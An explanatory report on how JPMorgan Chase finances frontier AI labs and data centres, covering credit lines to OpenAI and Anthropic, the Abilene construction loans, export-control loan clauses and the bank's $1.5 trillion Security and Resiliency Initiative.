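# JPMorgan Chase as a financier of AI infrastructure and frontier AI labs

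## How a bank funds AI, and JPMorgan's credit to OpenAI and other labs

JPMorgan Chase is the largest bank in the United States, with more than $4 trillion of assets. It takes deposits and lends to households and companies, and its investment bank helps companies and governments raise money from investors. Both businesses now deal heavily with artificial intelligence. JPMorgan lends to frontier labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable AI models, and to developers of the data centres where those models run. It also helps AI companies sell shares. Its $1.5 trillion Security and Resiliency Initiative, a programme for industries the bank considers important to US security, includes AI.

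Press reports on such deals often merge the money a bank itself lends, the total from a group of lenders, and the money the bank only helps a client raise from others. These amounts can differ greatly. Bank of America, the second-largest US bank, gave OpenAI a $520 million credit line in 2026. Reuters' *BofA extends first US$520 million loan to OpenAI ahead of IPO* (2026) cites the bank's internal count that it had helped AI-related companies raise nearly $500 billion since 2025, almost a thousand times the size of that credit line.

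### Interest and fees

A bank earns interest when it lends. It charges borrowers a higher rate than it pays depositors and other creditors, and loses money if a borrower fails to repay. It earns fees when it arranges a loan that others help to fund, keeps a credit line open, or sells a client's shares or bonds. Work done for fees generally ties up less of the bank's own money, and for a shorter time.

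Most large corporate loans carry a floating rate, which is a benchmark plus a margin. The usual US benchmark is SOFR, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, which tracks the cost of borrowing cash overnight against US government bonds. Bankers state the margin in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so "SOFR plus 100 basis points" means one percentage point above the benchmark. The contract also contains covenants, which are conditions the borrower must meet, such as a limit on further debt. If the borrower breaks one, the lenders can usually demand repayment or renegotiate.

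The labs' bank loans are mostly revolving credit facilities, which let a company borrow, repay and borrow again up to an agreed limit for a fixed period. While the company borrows nothing, the facility is undrawn, and the banks typically collect a small fee for keeping the money available. Data centres need construction loans, which the lender pays out as the building goes up and the owner usually refinances once it is finished and let. A bridge loan is a short-term loan that the borrower expects to replace with longer-term financing. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the lab xAI, had one due in September 2027, and its bankers were preparing a bond sale to pay it off, according to The Business Times' *SpaceX bankers prepare for bond sale of at least US$20 billion* (2026).

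Few banks want to hold a multibillion-dollar loan alone, so the bank that arranges one usually divides it among many lenders, a process called syndication. If the arranger has underwritten the loan, it must lend whatever amount the others do not. Similarly, a bank that underwrites a share sale promises to buy any shares that investors do not. In a best-efforts sale, the bank looks for investors but does not promise to cover a shortfall. A bank that has already made a loan can still transfer some of the risk through a synthetic risk transfer, a contract in which it keeps the loan and pays investors to bear part of any losses.

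### From the lab to the lender

A lab that wants more computing power usually signs a long contract with a cloud company. This may be a hyperscaler, one of the largest, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, or a neocloud, a newer company such as CoreWeave or Volta that rents out AI chips, often bought with debt. The cloud company often leases its building from a data-centre developer, which borrows from banks to build it and counts on the rent to repay them. The cloud company may also borrow to buy the chips. The lab pays for computing power over the life of its contract, while the debt for the building and the machines is on other companies' balance sheets.

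OpenAI has used this arrangement deliberately. "How does [OpenAI] leverage other people's balance sheets?" was how a senior executive at the company described the strategy in The Irish Times' *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions*, a Financial Times analysis from November 2025. The analysis put the debt tied to OpenAI at almost $100 billion:

- SoftBank (the Japanese technology investor), Oracle and CoreWeave had borrowed at least $30 billion to invest in OpenAI or help build its data centres.
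- The investment group Blue Owl and computing companies such as the developer Crusoe relied on OpenAI deals to service about $28 billion of loans.
- Banks were in talks to lend another $38 billion to Oracle and the developer Vantage for further OpenAI sites.

Since the $38 billion was still under negotiation, the debt already in place was nearer $58 billion. That figure could also be too low, because several partners had borrowed more without explicitly tying it to OpenAI. JPMorgan had lent about $10 billion of this debt for OpenAI's first US data centre, in Abilene, Texas, which was more than twice OpenAI's entire credit line from all its banks. OpenAI itself had little debt, but it had signed $1.4 trillion of computing deals to run over eight years, against expected annualised revenue of $20 billion. Its partners' lenders were indirectly relying on OpenAI finding a great deal of money that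 it did not yet have.

In July 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* described a possible loan guarantee by the chipmaker Nvidia, which would put a supplier's credit behind a lab's computing power. Oracle announced on 20 November 2026 that it had all the funding it needed to deliver its OpenAI contract. According to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract*, the money came from share and bond sales that month and from vendor financing, which is credit from equipment suppliers. Anthropic also relies on other companies' borrowing. KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* named Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and the investment firm Blackstone, but not JPMorgan, as the providers of $63 billion for Broadcom chips and networking gear that Anthropic will use.

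Banks also lend to SoftBank, which borrows to buy OpenAI shares. In mid-2026 SoftBank sought a $10 billion loan against its existing stake, adding a corporate guarantee after an earlier version of the loan stalled (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders*). Lenders probably did not want to depend on shares in an unlisted company, which they might struggle to sell in a crisis. In September SoftBank closed a two-year loan of $11.9 billion to fund its OpenAI investment, with commitments from around 20 banks, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026). The total does not show how much each bank committed, and these facts are not enough to attribute either loan to JPMorgan.

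### OpenAI's 2024 credit line

JPMorgan's direct credit to OpenAI is much smaller than its data-centre lending. OpenAI announced a $4 billion revolving credit facility in *New Credit Facility Enhances Financial Flexibility* on 3 October 2024. The nine banks in the facility were JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Santander, Wells Fargo, SMBC, UBS and HSBC. The facility was undrawn at closing. Together with the $6.6 billion OpenAI had just raised from investors, it gave the company access to more than $10 billion.

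The terms come from CNBC's *OpenAI gets $4 billion revolving credit line*. OpenAI could draw on the line over three years and had an option to increase it by $2 billion. The line was unsecured, meaning OpenAI pledged no assets that the banks could seize if it failed to pay. The interest rate was SOFR plus 100 basis points.

SOFR stood at just over 5% that week, which made the full rate roughly 6%. Had OpenAI drawn the whole $4 billion and kept it for a year at that rate, it would have owed

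$4 billion × (5% + 1%) = $240 million.

With the extra $2 billion, the bill would have been $360 million. Most of this would only have covered the market cost of money. The margin, the banks' charge for taking OpenAI's credit risk, is 1%, or $40 million a year on $4 billion. Split equally among the nine lenders, that would have given each about $4.4 million a year for putting about $444 million at risk.

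OpenAI did not disclose how the banks divided the facility, so JPMorgan's share is unknown. The best clue came nearly two years later, when Reuters, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that Bank of America's $520 million made it one of OpenAI's largest lenders. If that is right, most of the other banks had probably committed about that much or less, and JPMorgan's share was more likely hundreds of millions of dollars than billions. This is a guess, because one or two banks could have lent far more and Bank of America would still be among the largest lenders.

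It is also unclear whether JPMorgan led the group. A syndicated loan has lead arrangers, who negotiate the terms and recruit the other banks, and an administrative agent, who handles payments and notices between the borrower and lenders. Latham & Watkins (2024), the law firm that represented the lead arrangers and the administrative agent, did not name them. OpenAI put JPMorgan first in a list that is not alphabetical, which may reflect a leading role.

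### Why lend so cheaply to a company that loses money?

A margin of one percentage point is about what established companies with sound credit ratings pay. OpenAI was not such a company in 2024, when it expected to lose about $5 billion on revenue of $3.7 billion, a person close to the company told CNBC. At that rate, the whole credit line would have covered less than ten months of losses.

Some of the reasons the banks were comfortable lending to OpenAI are on record. Investors had just valued the company at $157 billion and put in $6.6 billion of new money. Shareholders take losses before lenders do, so fresh equity protects a bank even when the company burns through cash. Revenue had reached $300 million a month, up 1,700% since the start of 2023, and OpenAI expected $11.6 billion in 2025. Many of the banks were also OpenAI customers, according to OpenAI, so they had a commercial relationship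 to look after. It is only an inference that any of this lowered the price of the credit.

OpenAI also did not need the money immediately, which probably helped. An undrawn credit line earns a bank a fee and costs it little. It still carries risk, because a company is most likely to draw on it after running out of other sources of cash, which is also when a bank least wants to lend.

Banks may also lend in the hope of later fees. Reuters noted that a very large initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, can bring banks hundreds of millions of dollars and years of follow-on business. That is a strong reason to accept a thin return on the loan, whose margin is at most $40 million a year for all nine banks together. The evidence is clearest for Bank of America, which had turned OpenAI down twice and was not in the 2024 group. Drawing on Bloomberg's reporting,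 杨 wrote in *怕错过OpenAI IPO？* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that the prospect of an OpenAI IPO was a key reason the bank changed its mind. 杨 added that banks competing for such roles often expect their lending to count in their favour, although no written agreement provides for it. No comparable account exists of JPMorgan's decision in 2024. JPMorgan had the same incentive, but it is an inference that this influenced its decision.

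### The line since 2024

According to The Irish Times, OpenAI had still not drawn on the facility in November 2025. On 31 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had expanded the facility to about $4.7 billion and that it remained undrawn. Mizuho and Royal Bank of Canada had joined the original nine banks, including JPMorgan. A further $520 million from Bank of America then took OpenAI's available credit above $5 billion. The facility's original three-year term would end in October 2027, but OpenAI gave no new end date when it expanded the facility, so the current term is uncertain. OpenAI's last public statement that the facility was undrawn was in March 2026.

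Equity has provided far more of OpenAI's funding than the credit line. The March announcement was mainly about a $122 billion funding round, about 26 times the size of the credit line, at a valuation of $852 billion. Over $3 billion of it came from individual investors whom OpenAI reached through banks. In November, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) described a further raise that was more than twice the credit available to the company. The credit line is best understood as a reserve that lets OpenAI commit money elsewhere with less fear of running short. There is no sign that it has paid for any chips or training runs.

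### Anthropic and SpaceX

JPMorgan has also lent to Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. Anthropic obtained a five-year, $2.5 billion revolving credit facility in May 2025, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic raises $2.5B in debt to finance growth investments* (2025) listed JPMorgan among the facility's seven underwriters. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the facility was meant to provide flexibility to support growth, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Seeks Billions of Dollars in New Credit Amid IPO Preparations*.

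Anthropic's credit line grew sharply as the company prepared to go public. Its target was roughly $10 billion in August 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s pre-IPO credit facility set to exceed $10 billion, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). *Anthropic全力冲刺“世纪IPO”* (2026), by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, reported that by 4 September the company was close to settling on $15 billion, with Morgan Stanley in the lead and JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Citi in major roles. The report cited people familiar with the talks and cautioned that details could change. Anthropic had asked the most active lead banks for about $1.25 billion each, the next tier for about $1 billion, and the rest for $750 million or less. If JPMorgan belonged to the top tier, as its role suggests, its own commitment would be around $1.25 billion, or a twelfth of the total. This estimate is the closest there is to a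 public figure for JPMorgan's own commitment to a frontier lab.

Anthropic hardly needed the cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads its prospectus as showing about $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion of computing commitments. A $15 billion credit line would cover less than 2% of those commitments. The banks had more to gain from the IPO. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the sale had raised about $93.5 billion, from 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were the lead book-running managers, the banks that collect investors' orders and allot shares. JPMorgan came first among eight further book-running managers. Nearly all of the money raised went to Anthropic, and the announcement did not break down the banks' fees.

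The list of underwriters closely matches the list of lenders. Of the 17 banks that 财联社 listed as lenders in the credit line, 16 became book-running managers of some rank in the IPO; only Japan's Sumitomo Mitsui is missing. Every bank with a prominent part in the loan was in the top two tiers of the share sale, and the lesser lenders that took part were in the tier below. This overlap makes it hard to treat the lending and the fee work as separate decisions, but it does not prove that Anthropic traded roles for credit, since the same few banks dominate both businesses.

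SpaceX also enlarged its revolving credit facility, from $1.5 billion to $5 billion, a month before its IPO in June 2026. The company, which had recently merged with xAI, raised $75 billion in the IPO, as Ruwitch (2026) reported in *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*. Extra shares sold under the underwriters' option later took the total to $86.2 billion. JPMorgan took part in the share sale, which helped put it at the top of Bloomberg's 2026 ranking of banks by US share sales, according to 财联社. Its part in SpaceX's credit line is not on record.

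OpenAI has not yet gone public. 杨 reported that the company filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026 with help from Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, and was talking to other banks about joining them. PYMNTS reported that the IPO was expected in 2027.

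## Loans for AI data centres

JPMorgan led two of the best-known construction loans for AI data centres, both for the campus that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas. Borrowers draw these loans to pay for buildings, cooling and electrical equipment, whereas OpenAI has kept its bank credit line as a reserve.

### How a construction loan works

A developer normally starts by finding a site with access to electricity and persuading a cloud company to sign a long lease before most of the building exists. The rent will eventually repay the loan, so the bank studies the tenant's finances at least as closely as the developer's.

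The developer and its investors then form a joint venture, a separate company that owns the site, holds the lease and takes out the loan. If the project fails, the lenders can seize what this company owns, but they usually have little claim on its owners' other assets. Such structures helped technology companies move more than $120 billion of data-centre spending off their balance sheets in under two years, according to *AI data center financing and litigation risks*, a survey by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

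The owners pay part of the cost themselves, usually before the bank pays out much, and this equity takes the first losses. The bank decides how much to lend on top by looking at the cost of the project and at the rent. A common test of the rent is the debt service coverage ratio:

coverage = yearly rent after running costs ÷ yearly interest and repayments.

At a ratio of 1.3, the rent after costs could fall by 23% and still cover the debt payments. Banks generally accept a lower ratio when the tenant has strong credit.

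The bank pays out the loan in stages. Every month or so the developer submits bills for finished work, an engineer acting for the lenders checks them, and the bank releases the next instalment. The joint venture owes interest only on what it has drawn. Since an unfinished building earns no rent, the budget normally includes this interest, and part of the loan is used to pay it.

Once the building is ready and the tenant starts paying rent, the owners can replace the construction loan with longer-term debt, often by selling bonds backed by the rent or by a mortgage on the building. This repays the construction lenders, who can then lend the money again. Switch, a US data-centre operator, had raised about $3.5 billion from asset-backed bonds by October 2025, according to Mason's (2026) study for S&P Global Market Intelligence.

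This last step depends on investors wanting the bonds. Scott Wilcoxen, who heads digital infrastructure investment banking at JPMorgan, said deals had become too large for any one of the markets for mortgage-backed bonds, asset-backed bonds or privately placed project bonds to absorb. "It's going to take all of them," he said in Fortune's *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (2025).

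### Abilene

Abilene is the first site of Stargate, a data-centre programme that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced in January 2025 with plans to spend $500 billion. Crusoe builds the campus and owns it jointly with Primary Digital Infrastructure, a data-centre investment firm, and funds managed by Blue Owl. Oracle leases the whole campus for 15 years, fills it with chips and rents the computing power to OpenAI.

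The owners began with a $3.4 billion joint venture for two buildings, which Crusoe (2024) announced in October 2024. JPMorgan arranged a $2.3 billion construction loan for this phase, according to *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* by Kirkland & Ellis, the law firm that advised on it. In May 2025 a group of lenders led by JPMorgan provided a $7.1 billion loan for six more buildings, according to Commercial Observer's *JP Morgan Chase Lends $7B on Oracle-Leased Texas Data Center Development* (2025). Work on those six had started in March, before the loan closed, so the owners presumably paid for the early stages.

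In the table, the second-phase cost and power are the campus totals minus the first phase.

| | First phase | Second phase | Whole campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Power | 206 MW | 994 MW | 1,200 MW |
| Cost without chips | $3.4 billion | $11.6 billion | $15 billion |
| Construction loan | $2.3 billion | $7.1 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Debt as share of cost | 68% | 61% | 63% |
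| Cost per megawatt | $16.5 million | $11.7 million | $12.5 million |

The first phase looks expensive per megawatt, possibly because its plans already included 300 megawatts of on-site power generation, more than the first two buildings could use.

These ratios assume that the $15 billion covers the whole campus and includes the loans, and the evidence favours that reading. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025) links the sum to all eight buildings, and TechSpot describes it as debt and equity together. The Financial Times figures in DBTA's *Oracle Makes $40B Deal with NVIDIA for AI Data Center in Texas* also nearly add up to it, with $9.6 billion of loans and around $5 billion of the owners' cash. The FT's loan total is $0.2 billion higher than the sum of the two announced loans, for unclear reasons. Commercial Observer, however, described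 the $15 billion as a joint venture for the second phase alone. If so, the campus would have cost $18.4 billion and debt would be only 51% of it.

The $15 billion excludes the roughly 400,000 Nvidia GB200 chips that Oracle planned to buy for the site for about $40 billion. With the chips, the total is about $55 billion, of which the two construction loans would cover 17%. A bank that finances an AI data centre may therefore be funding a fairly small part of the cost of its computing power.

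The amount JPMorgan lent from its own funds is less certain. Coen (2025) wrote in *JP Morgan Chase Supplies $2.3B for Texas Data Center Project* that the bank provided the first loan. The Information reported that JPMorgan had agreed to lend more than $7 billion for the second, while Commercial Observer described a consortium. Bank of America was among the other lenders, according to TBPN Digest's *Crusoe Energy secures $15B financing for 1.2 GW Abilene data center campus* (2025). That summary of an interview with Crusoe's chief executive gets his name wrong, so it deserves some caution. The roughly $10 billion that The Irish Times attributed to JPMorgan is probably the rounded total of both loans, including other lenders' money, though JPMorgan may have provided most of it. Commercial Observer called the second loan a "balance sheet deal", which usually means lenders plan to keep a loan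 instead of packaging it into bonds.

The campus is at least partly in use. By October 2025 Crusoe was operating it for OpenAI and Oracle, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Partner Crusoe Valued at $10 Billion in New Funding Round* (2025). Crusoe (2025) had expected to power up the second phase in mid-2026, but in August 2026 Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* still counted the campus as under construction. It is unclear whether all eight buildings are now running, or whether the owners have refinanced either loan. These figures exclude a separate 900-megawatt campus in Abilene that Crusoe announced for Microsoft in March 2026.

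### JPMorgan among its rivals

Few data-centre loans are nearly as large as Abilene's. Mason estimated that lenders committed $121.91 billion to US data-centre properties in 2025. The average loan was $1.2 billion but the median was $40 million, so a small number of very large loans made up most of the money. Abilene's second loan was almost 180 times the median.

Mason used machine learning to match a list of data centres with records of property loans, then researched the mortgages above $500 million by hand. These mortgages made up 80% of the total, so the estimate is probably more reliable for large loans than for small ones. The estimate counts the full amount borrowers may draw, which can be more than they have drawn so far.

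The study does not rank banks, and there seems to be no public ranking of data-centre lenders. JPMorgan led or provided the two Abilene loans and a $2 billion loan for a campus near Salt Lake City that the developer Novva was building with the investment firm CIM Group. These loans add up to $11.4 billion, or about 9% of Mason's total for 2025. By this rough measure, JPMorgan is among the largest arrangers, but its own share of the money is smaller. The figure also leaves out other loans in which it took part, such as a $6.92 billion loan to the data-centre company QTS in December 2025, which had 11 lenders. An equal split would have made each lender's share about $630 million.

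Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo also lent to QTS. The same large banks compete for the biggest loans and then share them, so any single bank's rank matters less than it seems. The size of these loans also limits how much of the risk a bank will keep. JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley have looked for ways to pass on some of the risk from loans such as the $38 billion for Oracle sites in Texas and Wisconsin, according to The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks*.

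### Where a loan can fail

Delay is expensive because interest builds up while the rent has yet to start. The interest rate at Abilene is not public, but suppose it were 6.5%. With the full $9.4 billion drawn, each month of delay would cost

$9.4 billion × 6.5% ÷ 12 = about $51 million.

The owners may have set money aside for this. If that money runs out, they must put in more, or the lenders must decide whether to finance the rest of a building that would be hard to sell half-finished. A long enough delay may also let the tenant cancel the lease.

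Lenders are also at risk if a data centre is finished but has no electricity. CoStar's *First Stargate data center project lands $7.1 billion construction loan* (2025) noted that the developers at Abilene sought permits for gas turbines on the site. The turbines would reduce their dependence on the grid. Governments can also intervene. Thailand suspended construction of 49 data centres in September 2026 over their energy use, and a planned loan of up to $6 billion for a Thai data centre stalled at around the same time.

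The tenant may be financially weaker than the bank expected, or change its plans. In June 2026 Crusoe said it had paused work on a 1.8-gigawatt campus in Wyoming at its customer's request, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe набрала контрактов почти на 5 ГВт ИИ ЦОД* (2026). At Abilene, Oracle is the tenant, so it should owe the rent even if OpenAI stops paying Oracle. The lenders are still partly exposed to OpenAI's finances, because losing so large a customer would hurt Oracle too.

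The lease can also end before the borrower has repaid the debt. At an assumed 6.5%, a $9.4 billion loan repaid in equal yearly payments over 15 years would cost about $1 billion a year, and Oracle's lease would last just long enough to cover the payments. With the same payments but a ten-year lease, the owners would still owe about $4.2 billion when the lease ended. They would then have to persuade Oracle to renew or find a new tenant for what would probably be an ageing building.

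JPMorgan has accepted this kind of gap when lending against chips. In August 2026, it and the Japanese bank MUFG arranged a $2.6 billion loan for the neocloud CoreWeave. The loan runs for about five years, but the customer contracts behind it average about three (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*). With equal yearly repayments, CoreWeave would still owe about $1 billion after three years. Repaying the rest could depend on what customers would then pay for three-year-old chips, which is much harder to predict than the rent on a building.

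### What lenders can require: Bridge Data Centres

Banks guard against these risks through the loan contract. The borrower must meet some terms, called conditions precedent, before it receives any money. These may include a signed lease and a power supply agreement. Covenants apply for the life of the loan and may require the borrower to keep the building insured or tell the lenders about a change of tenant.

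In 2026 JPMorgan and Citigroup sought to add compliance with US chip rules to these terms. The borrower was Bridge Data Centres, a Singapore-based company owned by the US investment firm Bain Capital. Bridge had obtained a $2.8 billion loan in March 2025 for its data centres in Malaysia. The five-year loan was partly to refinance older debt, according to NewPages' *Bain Capital-owned Bridge Data gets record US$2.8 bil loan*. JPMorgan provided only part of it, as Bridge's president said in Data Center Dynamics' *Bridge Data Centres gets $2.8bn to fund APAC expansion* that more than 11 lead banks had committed money.

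One of Bridge's customers was Megaspeed, which bought computing capacity at a Malaysian site. The US government is investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled Nvidia chips into China, in breach of US export controls. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In a November 2026 article in The Information, *How JPMorgan, Citi Missed Megaspeed Risks*, Campbell faulted JPMorgan and Citi for overlooking the danger when they lent to Bridge. It is less clear whether ordinary checks in early 2025 would have revealed it. Bridge replaced Megaspeed with the cloud provider Zenlayer in early 2026 and told its lenders in a February memo.

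The customer's conduct matters to a bank even if the borrower has broken no law. A customer that loses access to chips or faces prosecution may stop paying the borrower, which needs that income to service its debt. US export rules also forbid anyone to finance a shipment they know violates the rules, so a bank that ignored warning signs could face legal trouble itself.

The loan with the new chip clause is a proposed larger version of the $2.8 billion loan. Bridge was in talks to increase the 2025 loan by $3.8 billion, to about $6.6 billion, according to The Business Times' *Bain's Bridge Data Centres seeks to upsize loan to US$6.6 billion* (2026). The stalled Thai loan was a separate deal, also for Bridge. Bridge declined to comment on what it called unverified information and market speculation.

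Bloomberg reported the clause on 18 November 2026. According to a summary of the report, *Citi and JPMorgan reportedly add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026), the clause makes Bridge responsible for following US export controls. It also covers the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign companies and people subject to special export restrictions. The banks could declare a default if they found a breach. The wording was more specific than the usual promise to obey sanctions, but it was still a draft.

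JPMorgan and Citi declined to comment to Bloomberg. Bloomberg's sources said the banks' New York head offices made the decision before Megaspeed's ties to Nvidia's former chief executive became news. The US investigation and the tightening of US chip rules are therefore more likely reasons for the clause than that scandal.

The clause's effect would depend on details that are not public. Bridge could more easily keep a promise about its own purchases than one about every customer, because data-centre customers often install their own chips and Bridge may know little about where those came from or who uses them. The banks would also have to discover any breach. Even then, demanding immediate repayment of $6.6 billion might bankrupt the borrower and cost the lenders money. The clause is probably more useful as leverage, for example to make Bridge remove a customer.

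Other lenders soon had similar worries because of new US rules. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send certain advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Some data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies also need a licence. By early December, the rules had delayed the syndication of Bridge's enlarged loan while JPMorgan and Citi sought stricter protections, according to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026). Part of the loan was for Malaysian facilities whose customers include ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

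When Bloomberg first reported the clause, about a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders said their firms had not changed their terms, so a borrower might have avoided the clause by choosing other banks. Within weeks, however, the Dutch bank ING, France's Natixis and Singapore's United Overseas Bank had joined Citi in asking whether Zankore, an Indonesian neocloud, could legally import and use its chips, according to AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026). Zankore had not drawn on its loan of up to $3.1 billion, and the loan's syndication had stalled.

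Lenders may now make a US licence a condition precedent for releasing money to buy chips, said Manoj Purush, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith. This protects the bank better than a covenant would, because the bank checks for the licence before it pays. It also puts more of the risk on the borrower. If a data-centre operator loses a customer that cannot get a licence, it may still have to pay for reserved power, construction work and interest on its own loans, Purush said.

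The new caution has slowed particular deals more than the overall market. According to Natixis, projects with Chinese owners or tenants accounted for $3.6 billion of the $48 billion in syndicated loans for Southeast Asian data centres since 2023. Across Asia Pacific, data-centre borrowers raised $36.9 billion between January and 2 December 2026, 45% more than in 2025.

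## AI in the Security and Resiliency Initiative

JPMorgan had already led both Abilene loans when it announced the Security and Resiliency Initiative on 13 October 2025, covering AI alongside mining, weapons, medicines and power. The launch release described the initiative as a ten-year, $1.5 trillion plan to "facilitate, finance and invest in" industries critical to national economic security. The bank would use up to $10 billion of its own money to buy stakes in companies, mainly in the United States.

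### What the $1.5 trillion counts

JPMorgan did not define "invest," "finance" or "facilitate." In banking, investing usually means buying shares, financing usually means lending, and facilitating usually means helping a client raise money from others, in which case the bank may put in none of its own.

Suppose a battery maker borrows $1 billion from ten banks, including JPMorgan, which arranges the loan and provides $100 million of it. JPMorgan has financed $100 million and facilitated the other $900 million. If it also buys $20 million of the company's shares, all $1.02 billion could count towards the target, though only $120 million is JPMorgan's own money.

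Some press coverage did not make this distinction. SiliconANGLE's *JPMorgan launches $10B tech, infrastructure investment initiative* (2025) said the bank would provide companies with $1.5 trillion of financing. If JPMorgan lent all of that itself and kept the loans, they would equal about a third of its $4.6 trillion of assets at the time. Only the $10 billion for equity is certainly the bank's own money, and it is less than 1% of the total.

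JPMorgan had already expected to facilitate and finance about $1 trillion of the $1.5 trillion for these industries over the decade. It now hoped to add up to $500 billion, an increase of 50%. The bank did not explain how it had arrived at the original $1 trillion, so outsiders cannot easily check how much business is additional.

### Where AI fits

At launch the initiative had four areas, which the bank divided into 27 sub-areas:

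- Supply chain and advanced manufacturing, including critical minerals, drug ingredients and robotics.
- Defence and aerospace, including drones, autonomous systems and secure communications.
- Energy independence and resilience, including batteries, the electricity grid and new kinds of nuclear power.
- Frontier and strategic technologies, including AI, cybersecurity and quantum computing.

The bank planned to refine and add to the sub-areas over time, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear energy included in JPMorganChase USD1.5 trillion initiative*. By April 2026, when JPMorganChase announced the initiative's expansion across Europe, pharmaceuticals and health technology had become a fifth area. An expansion to Canada followed in June, and the target stayed at $1.5 trillion.

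SiliconANGLE counted five technologies in the frontier area. JPMorgan has not published criteria a company must meet to qualify under any of them, and its bankers describe AI broadly. In J.P. Morgan's *Security and Resiliency in Action*, a podcast episode recorded in February 2026, Kristina Nilsson, global co-head of AI investment banking, described AI as including construction, electronics suppliers, data centres and the development of models and applications. That description would cover both frontier labs and construction firms that work on data centres.

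AI companies can also fall under the initiative's other areas. Chipmaking equipment and mobile robots belong to supply chain and manufacturing, military drones to defence, and power for data centres to energy. So even a full breakdown by area would not show how much of the initiative went to AI.

### Who chooses the investments

Jay Horine runs the initiative within the bank's global banking business. Kalita and Azhar reported for Reuters in February 2026, citing an internal memo, that Kevin Quinn leads frontier and strategic technologies. Quinn came from the CHIPS Program Office, the part of the US Commerce Department that awards subsidies for chip factories. Another appointee, Caroline Sambuco, had been an investment director for the same programme. Their experience is probably useful to a bank whose clients combine private loans with government money.

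A separate Strategic Investment Group makes the equity investments. Todd Combs, who previously managed investments at Berkshire Hathaway and sat on JPMorgan's board, heads the group. He works with the investment bank and the asset-management business to find opportunities among their clients, according to JPMorganChase's announcement of his appointment.

TBPN Digest's *Warren Buffett's protégé Todd Combs joins JPMorgan to lead $10B strategic investment* (2026) reports that deals reach Combs directly, through chief executive Jamie Dimon, or from other senior bankers. The group expects each deal to earn a financial return and benefit national security. Combs also negotiated an exemption from value at risk, a statistical estimate of how much a portfolio might lose. A limit on that measure would probably discourage large stakes in young companies. The summary dates the initiative's launch a year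 too early, so its other details may be unreliable.

An external advisory council chaired by Dimon meets periodically to advise on the initiative's strategy and investment priorities. Its first members included Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Michael Dell of Dell Technologies, former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency. JPMorgan has not said that the council approves individual deals. But Amazon sells computing power and Dell sells servers that AI companies need, so some members advise on priorities that could benefit their own businesses.

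### The national-security case

At the launch, Dimon mainly argued that the United States had become too dependent on unreliable foreign sources of minerals, products and manufacturing. For AI, the bank adds an argument about control. Nilsson compared AI to a liquid through which all the information of people, companies and governments will flow, and said countries were debating who would have access to it and influence over it. The underlying systems should therefore be trustworthy and not abuse that information.

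Justin Krauss, who leads the initiative's work on defence technology, said in the same episode that a data centre needs chips, turbines and skilled workers as well as money, and that a shortage of any of them can delay it. He also argued that autonomous vehicles and drones can keep soldiers out of danger.

The supply argument is stronger for minerals than for data centres. China dominates the processing of many critical minerals, and a US mine may struggle to find lenders if Chinese competitors can undercut it. AI data centres, by contrast, already attract enormous sums from private investors. A shortage of turbines or transformers may be a weakness, but a loan for a data centre does not necessarily improve national security.

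JPMorgan's main public documents on the initiative contain no AI-safety criterion. The launch release, the advisory council announcement, the release on Europe and the podcast do not mention testing models for dangerous capabilities or checking a lab's safety policy. Nilsson's remarks on trust concern the misuse of information. JPMorgan may ask about safety in its private reviews of borrowers and investments. Its public policy goals are mostly about speed. In the launch release, the bank listed "excessive regulations" among the obstacles to remove and promised to advocate rules on permitting, procurement and research that favour growth.

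### The first year

JPMorgan published the initiative's first results on 19 October 2026. It had financed and facilitated more than $230 billion of transactions and committed $5 billion of equity, half the equity it had planned, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorganChase Says It Committed $5 Billion in First Year of Security Plan* (2026). The bank did not say how much of the $5 billion it had paid out. BNN Bloomberg's *JPMorgan announces US$5B in investments in companies critical to U.S. national security* (2026), a Reuters story, described the equity as already invested and the whole $230 billion as "financed" by the bank, which makes both commitments sound firmer than they were.

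A target of $1.5 trillion over ten years implies an average of $150 billion a year. The first-year total exceeded that average by 53% and was 2.3 times the $100 billion a year that JPMorgan had expected before the initiative. JPMorgan now needs to average about $141 billion a year over the remaining nine years to reach the target.

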